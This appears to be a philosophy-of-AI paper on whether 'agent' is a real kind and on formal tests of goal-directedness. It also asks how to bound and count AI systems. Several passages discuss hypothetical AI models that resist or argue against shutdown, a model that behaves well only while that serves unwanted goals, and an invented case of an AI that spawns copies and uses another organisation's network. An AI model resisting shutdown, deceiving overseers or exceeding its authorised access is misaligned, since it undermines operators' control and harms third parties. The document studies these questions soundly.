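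Commercial demand might be that reason. A company that wants to hand over a whole job needs a system that can work alone, plan and act on the world, so it will pay for these properties together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software firm Salesforce aimed to have one billion agents in use by the end of 2025. Other customers want a narrow system that a person supervises closely, and their demand would separate these properties. Slater describes a similar case in biology, in which an environment favours birds with small or large beaks over those in between, and the population begins to split. The species may remain a useful category for decades during the split, but not indefinitely.

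The choice among these causes affects which systems count as agents. Grouping systems by reinforcement learning puts AlphaGo in the same category as a language model trained on long coding tasks, but grouping them by scaffold excludes AlphaGo. Grouping by commercial demand also excludes it, since DeepMind built AlphaGo for research. Slater quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on the general problem that people may lump or split a kind differently "depending on which mechanism one consults". Khalidi's version is the best at handling this problem because it allows several causes to produce the same network, but it still requires evidence that the network is the same in each case.

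### Disturbing the cluster

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a test of general intelligence that gives equal weight to ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning, working memory and mathematics. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, a paper drafted with extensive help from chatbots, objects that this treats intelligence as a checklist. Reynolds proposes that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, made up of the abilities and whatever keeps them together under strain. In humans the abilities correlate, and a person whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by relying on knowledge or paying closer attention. A language model, by contrast, may seem to remember a user's preferences only because the earlier conversation is still part of its input, and it loses that ability if someone removes the text.

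Reynolds concludes that evaluators should give more weight to the abilities that others depend on, and should test whether abilities last. Reynolds suggests illustrative weights, including 14% for reasoning and 6% for processing speed. These don't fit the paper's argument very well. Reynolds's main complaint about equal weights is that they are too lenient towards systems that cannot store new memories, but the suggested weight for storage is 7%. A system that could not store new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90 under equal weights and 93 under the suggested ones.

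The stability tests are more useful. Evaluators would test a system in all ten areas, change the conditions by adding a delay, removing a scaffold or altering the type of question, and test it again. For each change they would calculate the correlation r between the old and new scores across the ten areas, and combine these into an average r̄. The result is a profile stability index:

pCSI = (1 + r̄) / 2

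A profile index of 1 means that the system's strengths and weaknesses kept their pattern, while 0.5 means that the old scores did not predict the new ones at all. The index can miss a complete breakdown, because if every score falls by half, the pattern is unchanged and the index is still 1. Two other measures are therefore needed, which cover whether a system retains what someone has taught it and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

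The index also measures how well one system keeps its properties, whereas a kind requires properties to go together across systems. To test whether "agent" is such a kind, a researcher could remove the memory from several dozen coding systems and score all four dimensions before and after. If only goal complexity fell, the dimensions would look like separate parts that developers happen to combine. If autonomy fell too, the two would seem to share a cause. It would be most striking if systems without their usual memory began to write notes to themselves in a file and returned to their earlier scores, which would be homeostasis in something close to Boyd's sense. The test would need several underlying models, since Gringras found that the same scaffold can shift two models' scores in opposite directions.

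### When the label adds nothing

Even a stable cluster may be less useful for prediction than its cause. In an invented example, a regulator has records on 100 agents and 100 tools. Eighty of the agents and 10 of the tools were trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks. Half of all systems with this training misbehave, compared with 5% of those without it. The table gives the expected number of misbehaving systems in each group.

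| | With long-task training | Without it | Total misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 40 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 41 |
| 100 tools | 5 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | 9.5 |

Agents misbehave at a rate of 41% and tools at 9.5%, so the label seems to be a strong predictor. Within each column, however, the difference disappears. With M for misbehaviour and T for long-task training:

P(M | T, agent) = P(M | T, tool) = 0.50

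P(M | no T, agent) = P(M | no T, tool) = 0.05

Once a regulator knows how developers trained a system, learning that it is an agent doesn't change the regulator's estimate of how likely it is to misbehave. Philosophers say that the training *screens off* the label "agent" from the misbehaviour.

The label is still useful when the training is undisclosed, because it indicates what the training probably was. But it is a poor guide to intervention. Reclassifying a trained agent as a tool, or making it behave more like one without retraining it, would leave its risk at 50%. A regulator who inspected all 100 agents would reach 41 of the 50.5 systems expected to misbehave, while inspecting the 90 systems with long-task training would reach 45 with ten fewer inspections.

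Screening off is compatible with agents being a kind. On Khalidi's account we should expect it, because a kind's core properties cause the others. But it raises the question of whether "system trained on long tasks" would be a better category than "agent". The answer depends on how many causes misbehaviour has. If a dozen features of training, scaffold and deployment each contributed a little, and nobody could measure them all, the label "agent" might carry information that no single feature did. The label would also add something if, among systems trained on long tasks, agents misbehaved more often than tools. Researchers can check this by comparing agents and tools with the same training, which is more informative than comparing the raw rates.

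None of the four dimensions describes a system's goals, so a model fine-tuned to argue against shutdown would receive the same profile as its well-behaved control. Any link between the cluster and misbehaviour therefore has to be established from evidence about actual systems, not from the definition.

### A space of systems without a cluster

The main objection to treating agents as a cluster is that the dimensions may vary independently. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles. If developers can build almost any of them, and knowing three of a system's scores doesn't help to predict the fourth, then possible systems don't form a cluster. "Agent" would just be a name for one region of the space of profiles, as "tall and rich" is for people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples give the objection some support. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy of the four systems but below-average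 generality. They also stress that changing a system's tools or deployment can alter its profile without changing the underlying model.

Part of the objection is too strict, because a cluster doesn't need a gap separating its members from everything else. Height and weight vary continuously, but knowing a person's height still improves a guess at their weight. Slater's condition requires only that some of the properties make the others probable, so a continuous spread of systems would be compatible with it as long as the dimensions were correlated. The boundary between agents and other systems would then be a matter of choice, but that choice wouldn't affect predictions based on the scores.

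Serpico and Guala reply instead that a continuous spread may be an artefact of looking at a single moment. Body mass index varies smoothly across a population, but severe obesity and severe undernourishment both tend to persist, and some of the people in the middle are moving towards one or the other. AI products could be similar. A chat assistant with a few tools may look halfway between a tool and an agent because its developer is still turning it into an agent. This hypothesis about product lines would fail if halfway systems remained popular for years.

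Deciding between these possibilities would take a sample of AI systems that were not selected for being agents, including route planners, spam filters and thermostats. Systems that share an underlying model should not count as independent cases, because their similarities may come from that model. Raters would score each dimension without seeing the other scores, and a statistician would then try to predict each of a system's four scores from the other three. If the predictions were no better than guessing the average, that would mean there is no cluster. If they were good for systems from existing developers but failed for those from new ones, the cluster would probably reflect the habits of a few companies.

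Two further kinds of data would test the explanations. Scoring the same products every few months would show whether systems in the middle move towards one end, as Serpico and Guala's account would suggest. An experiment could also take identical copies of a model, give some reinforcement learning on long tasks and the others an equal amount on short tasks, and run them all in the same scaffold. If autonomy and goal complexity both rose only in the copies trained on long tasks, that training could be Boyd's mechanism. If both rose equally in the two groups, or one rose without the other, the explanation would have to come from the scaffold or the market.

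## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

To check whether agents share other properties, researchers first need a way to decide which systems are agents. Several have proposed formal tests that build on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer taking what Dennett called the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do by applying the laws of physics to its construction. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs suggest will satisfy its desires. On Dennett's view, an observer is justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

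*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. A falling stone could be said to want to reach the ground, but that desire wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola, as Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. There is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards AlphaGo's policy network, which means explaining its behaviour by its goals. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts good play, while describing the network as a mapping from positions to moves takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

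### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. An observer records the system's inputs x and outputs y over T steps, and calculates how probable those outputs would be under each description. M_g is the probability averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is the probability averaged over a set of input-output rules. If the observer begins with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

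P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

To find M_g, the observer works out which actions would be best for each goal at each step, using a model of the environment. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε gives the probability of the behaviour for one goal u:

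π_u = ∏(best steps) 1/b_t × ∏(other steps) 1/(A − b_t) × 1/[(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

Here A is the number of available actions and b_t is the number that tie for best at step t. The system took a best action on T⁺ of the T steps, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. M_g is the weighted average of π_u over the goals.

The input-output rules link each context to an action. In the experiments, the system moved around a grid, and a context consisted of the kind of cell in front of it and the direction of its last move. If context c occurred T_c times and the system responded with action i on T_c,i of them, then:

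M_d = ∏(contexts) (A − 1)! · ∏(actions) T_c,i! / (T_c + A − 1)!

This formula assigns equal probability to all actions when a context first occurs, then shifts probability towards whatever the system has done in that context before. It therefore favours systems that always respond to a context in the same way.

The grid contained walls and balloons of four colours, and each possible goal was to reach one balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

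| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

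For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means that the behaviour was about 940 times as probable under the goals as under the rules. The test also classified the roundabout trip as an agent's, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. For the trip with a change of destination, Orseau and colleagues used a version of M_g that lets the goal change. With a fixed goal, the agent figure was 92.14, and the test would have classified the trip as a device's.

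Two invented cases show the arithmetic. Suppose that a system facing up takes four steps up and four to the right through open space, and arrives at a balloon. It has four possible actions, and there are four equally weighted goals. All eight steps were best for that balloon. Up and right were equally good on the first four steps, and only right was best after that:

π_u = (1/2)⁴ × 1/9 = 1/144

With a weight of 1/4, this goal contributes 1/576 to M_g, and the other goals can only add to that. On the device side, there were five steps where the system faced an empty cell after moving up, and it went up on four of them and right on the other. There were two steps where it faced an empty cell after moving right, and it went right on both. On the last step it faced the balloon and went right.

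M_d = 1/280 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/11,200

P(agent) ≥ (1/576) / (1/576 + 1/11,200) ≈ 0.95

If the observer treated the balloon as an empty cell, M_d would double and the minimum probability of "agent" would fall to 0.91. The route matters more. A system that took a different shortest route to the same balloon, alternating up and right, would have had two equally good options on seven of its eight steps. Its goal would contribute only 1/4,608, compared with an M_d of 1/5,600, so the probability of "agent" could be as low as 0.55.

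Suppose a system walks two laps of 24 steps each along the walls of a square room. Over both laps, in each of the four directions, it faces an empty cell ten times and carries on, and faces a wall twice and turns.

M_d = [(3! · 10!/13!) × (3! · 2!/5!)]⁴ = (1/286 × 1/10)⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴

If half the steps happened to be best for each balloon, with one best action per step, then:

M_g = (1/3)²⁴ × 1/49 × 1/C(48, 24) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷

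The device explanation makes the walk more than six trillion times as probable. Its advantage grows as the walk continues, because M_d learns the rule. M_d gives the first lap a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the second, given the first, about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

The calculation always favours one of two descriptions, even when both are poor. For the 100 random steps, guessing each action with probability one in four would have given a figure of 138.6, better than either the device or the agent explanation. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind raised two other objections. A system that makes a single choice between two options produces too little behaviour for either description to be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The method also uses only a system's actual behaviour, so luck can look like purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right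 size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent.

Choosing the rules that a device might follow is a further difficulty. In theory, an observer could include every rule that a computer can follow and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs would themselves plan towards goals. If such a planner takes c extra bits to describe, the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than a factor of 2ᶜ, however purposeful the behaviour looks. Orseau and colleagues consider also giving less weight to slow programs, which weakens this limit. Agents then have an unfair advantage, because the calculation ignores the computation their planning requires, and almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, but the verdict may then depend on how large a penalty the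 observer chooses as well as on the system.

### Changing what actions do

By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, an agent would adapt its *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this criterion, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock in a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Testing this takes experiments as well as observation.

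The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses a direction D, ends up in position X, and gets a utility U of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of cheese, and going left gives it 0.30. If experimenters reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this, the two chances swap and it should start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips.

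Kenton and colleagues record these responses in a graph with two layers. The *object-level* variables, D, X and U, take a value each time the mouse makes a choice. Each has a *mechanism* variable, marked with a tilde, that sets how it depends on the others. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be. Experimenters can change a mechanism for many rounds and wait for the mouse to adjust. They can also change an object-level variable in a single round, which gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

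The procedure for finding agents then has three steps:

1. Change one variable while holding all the others fixed, and see which variables respond. If V responds to W, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat for every pair.
2. Mark an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ as *terminal* if Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenters cut W off from everything it affects, but stops responding once they cut V off from everything it affects.
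3. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from W̃ to Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the graph has these arrows, as well as one from each mechanism to its own variable:

D → X → U

X̃ → D̃ (not terminal)

Ũ → D̃ (terminal)

The arrow from Ũ survives the first cut because U affects nothing else. It disappears after the second because, if the mouse's choices no longer moved it, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese is. The arrow from X̃ does not survive the first cut, because if cheese arrived regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and treats position as only a means to the cheese.

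Such a graph can reveal influence that designers have overlooked. An earlier analysis proposed rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers often build such models from past user data, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that such a recommender does influence the user in a goal-directed way.

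The procedure provably recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Neither of these is likely to hold exactly outside a simulation. The procedure also wrongly merges two agents into one when they share a goal, as a person and a robot assistant might.

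Whether a thermostat is classified as an agent depends on whether the system includes its designers. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the fixed weights of AlphaGo's policy network would not adapt if the rules of Go changed, but training under the new rules would have produced different weights.

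Language models fit this scheme less neatly, because a model with fixed weights can respond to a written description of changed circumstances. A commenter on the summary of *Discovering Agents* that its authors posted online pointed out that humans can also change their policy in response to a single event. This blurs the distinction between a policy and a single action. For a language model, one could treat the prompt as the event and ask whether the model acts differently after reading that its actions have different effects.

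### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with the distinction between the two layers. People can model the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in models that include them. Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), drops the distinction and gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

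An unskilled agent may still pursue a goal, so MEG doesn't assume perfect choices. For each level of success at the goal, it uses the most random policy that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision, this policy has the form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The system observes s and chooses an option d, and E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from doing so. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases it approaches the best choice. The score uses the β that best predicts what the system actually does:

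MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_D (ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n))]

The sum covers all the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each one, and E_π is an average over the system's actual behaviour. When the system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation must also account for later choices.

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse, and not getting it is worth −1. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the same 80% chance of going towards the cheese.

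MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, the same as one that went towards it 80% of the time, because a negative β predicts the first mouse's behaviour as well as a positive β predicts the second's. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give running away a negative score instead.

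If a system's goal is unknown, a computer can search a family of goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a 4-by-10 grid where wind could blow the system towards a cliff. An optimal policy's score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 with a one-square target to 16.8 with three squares, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. With four squares it was 18.9. The scores from the search stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted this better. The search can miss the best goal, as it did with one square, where the best goal it found scored only 34.3 and the intended goal scored 37.8.

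The measure was also sensitive to mistakes. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored just 2.4 for the intended goal and 26.1 for the best goal found. This is probably because π_β assigns a much lower probability to disastrous mistakes than to harmless ones, whereas random actions are as likely to lead off the cliff as into a detour.

MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, which grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes ten correct choices between on and off scores 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9, the same as a mouse that goes to the cheese ten times. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system is sophisticated. It doesn't rule out luck either, because MEG uses only behaviour in the situations that arose. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining MEG with interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* to distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit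 the behaviour.

They also warn against scoring a language model by its own text, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be to produce exactly those outputs. Researchers have to choose something the text affects to score instead, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong thing.

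### Measurements on language models

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures don't separate the two. They compared each model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

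GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Each R is an average result. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random choices, and 1 means it used its abilities fully. Suppose random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three to five that were each 5 to 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. To estimate R_full, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors on every block and picked the two that seemed tallest. A model that measured as carefully in the tower task as it did for the single block would match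 this builder.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on this task, or on a longer one that combined measuring, planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the data could not rule out full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Encouragement to "really go for it" improved results, but they remained well below what the model's abilities allowed.

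The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This is some evidence that a model's goal-directedness on one task predicts its goal-directedness on others, though all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks. The models are also old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

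A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues tested only how far each model pursued the goal in its prompt, and a model might stop taking measurements because it had learned to keep its answers short. A high score doesn't establish agency either, since a thermostat that does everything it is capable of would score 1.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an analysis of the internals of one model, GPT-OSS-20B. They described a maze to it in text and asked it to move towards a goal one step at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze made no significant difference, which shows that the model was responding to the goal's location and not just favouring certain directions.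 These changes resemble the interventions in *Discovering Agents*, but they altered the maze's layout, not the effects of the moves. Swapping what "up" and "down" do, and telling the model, would be a more direct test.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. A habit of approaching keys explains these moves better than the goal in the prompt does. The model's behaviour seems to mix goal-seeking with device-like responses, and a single score for a whole run can hide this.

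Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found. These results help interpret mistakes, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible on the model's own map. They are also more relevant than behaviour alone to Davoody Beni's criterion, which concerns what a system represents. However, a model may not use every plan that a probe finds.

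Even extensive behavioural data can leave a system's goals uncertain. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals could behave well as long as doing so served those goals.

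### Verdicts on the five systems

The tests differ in what a researcher needs to apply them. Orseau and colleagues' test requires a record of behaviour, a model of the environment, and lists of possible goals and rules. For Kenton and colleagues' test, the researcher must be able to change the effects of a system's actions and make the system aware of the change. MEG requires a candidate goal, or a family of them, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment. The score that Everitt and colleagues use requires a task that divides into parts, so that researchers can measure each ability separately.

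The table applies the three general tests to the five systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network, and Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and policies with fixed weights. The other entries come from applying the definitions.

| System | Goals against rules | Changed consequences | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent, unless its design process counts | Maximum for its on-off choices |
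| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent | Not an agent, unless its training counts | Probably high for winning, but impractical to calculate |
| Chat model | Depends on the goals and rules considered | Agent if it replies differently on learning that its replies have other effects | Uninformative for its own text |
| Same weights in a coding scaffold | Agent if it reaches one result by varied routes | Agent if it changes its commands when their effects change | High for passing tests, if it does so reliably |
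| Model fine-tuned to misbehave | Device if a trigger rule explains the behaviour as well as a goal | Depends on whether the behaviour changes with its effects | Could be high for a habit as well as a goal |

The tests disagree most about AlphaGo's policy network because they measure different things. Assuming the network has a goal predicts its moves very well in ordinary games, but the network would not adapt if the rules changed. The first fact is more useful for forecasting its next move in an ordinary game, and the second for planning to use it in a new setting.

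Experimenters could also change the consequences of arguing against shutdown, to help show whether a model that does so has a goal of survival or just a habit. They could tell it that the operators will keep systems that accept shutdown and switch off those that object. A model with a goal of survival should then stop objecting, while one with only a habit would continue. The experimenters would also have to ask the model which reply would keep it running, since a model that misunderstood or disbelieved them might keep arguing even if its goal were survival.

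## How the verdict depends on boundaries and purposes

A thermostat failed the causal test by itself but passed when the system included its designers. Someone had to decide what the system included before applying the test. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement of agency depends on choices like this one. They call a set of such choices a *reference frame*.

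### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues drew from living systems, but split the condition about norms into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires making a choice first, and they expect this to hold however people define agency.

The verdict depends most visibly on where the system's boundary is drawn. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which could count as part of the person holding it or not, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, the boundary could include the whole network and the program's random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice affects technical results, including which policy is optimal. A thermostat could be just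 the sensor and switch, with an electrical signal as its output, or it could include the heater, with heat as its output.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes an observer considers. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so it would be odd to call the wall the source of its fall. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their causal test depends on the variables in the model, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system can count as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another. For example, if the model includes the person who turns a thermostat's dial, the heating traces back to that person.

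Goals are harder still, because an observer can attribute one to anything that produces outputs. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C. Reinforcement learning has a formal version of this problem. If researchers assume that a system's behaviour was optimal and try to infer its reward, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. They therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, and choosing this principle is part of choosing a frame.

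Finally, an observer has to decide what counts as adapting. By a loose standard, a policy adapts whenever a change in its input changes its output. By a stricter standard, it never adapts, because it always gives the same action for the same input. AlphaGo's policy network meets only the loose standard, because it responds to each new position but follows the same rule throughout a game.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

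Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof that agency depends on them for future work. Their conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but some of the claims supporting it are narrower. On the source of action, for example, they claim only that the choice of variables changes the verdict in some cases. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that every verdict needs a frame, but not that changing the frame would always change the verdict. A person planning a journey, for instance, might count as an agent in every plausible frame.

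Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. This could mean that the system itself does not settle the choice, or that there is no good reason to prefer one frame to another. Their examples mostly support the first, weaker claim. Anyone who wants to predict a working thermostat has a strong reason to describe it as having the goal of keeping the room near 20°C, because that goal predicts nearly all of its choices. A reward of zero for everything predicts them no better than random guessing does.

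Experiments can also rule out goals. Suppose an engineer rewires the heating so that the signal for 20°C warms the room to 30°C. The broken thermostat will keep sending that signal even though it no longer achieves the supposed goal, while a working one will sense the heat and switch off. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave open which principles are defensible.

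Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on the observer's frame because, they argue, it would then be a property of perspective and not an objective feature of a system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly objects that, under the intentional stance, the verdict may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It prefers to explain how a system initiates its own actions, using laws that apply to the system at a coarse-grained level of description.

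Even after looking inside a system, someone has to choose how coarsely to describe it. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, which does. But "bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that switches fully on or off. The different classifications may come from describing the switch by itself in one case and its feedback loop with the room in the other.

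A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct. The comparison with agency is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency. But people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can still agree about what it would do if it were rewired.

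Some frames are simply mistaken. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines agents relative to the outcomes that an observer tracks and the period they consider, but denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of observation. One of the measures is *empowerment*, which is how much a system's choice of actions can affect what happens:

Emp = max I(A; Y)

A is a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and Y is the outcome the observer tracks. I(A; Y) is how many bits of information the actions provide about the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. A system with only one possible action has an empowerment of 0. If it has two actions that reliably lead to different outcomes, its empowerment is 1 bit.

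Tsiokos tested the measure in a small simulated world where an outside schedule determined the outcome. A model that wrongly treated the schedule as the system's own choice gave the system 1 bit of empowerment, while a correct model gave it 0. The mistake is like crediting a lamp on a timer with deciding when to come on. The result also depended on the period considered, since one change to the simulated world made no difference to empowerment over a single step but raised it over two or more. Tsiokos doesn't claim that these toy-world results establish anything about goals, but they do show that the answer can be calculated once someone has fixed a frame, and that a frame can be wrong about what a system controls.

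### Which AI system is being classified

The boundary drawn around an AI system can determine who pays for damage or whether a safety measure works. There are at least four candidates for the thing to classify.

| Unit | What it includes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that all copies of a model share | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Running copy | The weights and the text of one conversation or task | Until the conversation or task ends |
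| Product | One or more models with a scaffold, tools and stored memory | Possibly through several changes of weights |
| Group | Running copies that share work, perhaps from different models | As long as they continue to work together |

A file of weights on a disk does nothing, so it can be an agent only in the sense of having a capacity to act. The same file can support thousands of running copies at once, each pursuing what its own user asked for.

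*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented case to explain why it matters for the law where one AI system ends and another begins. A user lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection. The system starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another company and uses some small open-source models to look for nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the change. It is unclear who is to blame and how many AI actors there were.

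Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons for identifying AI systems. *Thin* identification links each action to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. *Thick* identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the systems themselves a reason to behave well, much as it can punish a shop employee who attacks someone, and not only the shop. They argue that thin identification will not be enough, because users often cannot predict or monitor what AI agents do.

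They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. But suppose both are content as long as at least one gets what she wants. Anna might then confess to what Betty did, and the law would do better to treat the pair as one agent and punish both. The number of agents therefore depends on how the twins' goals are related, not on how many bodies they have.

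The causal test merges two agents if they share a goal. That is an error when the test is meant to find every decision-maker, but it would be the right answer for deterring the twins in the second case.

The choice of unit, such as a model's weights or a running copy, already affects how companies deal with models that might resist shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of this risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise will reassure a system only if what the company preserves shares the system's goals. A running copy might have a goal that only it can satisfy, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Preserving the weights would then do nothing to stop that copy from resisting.

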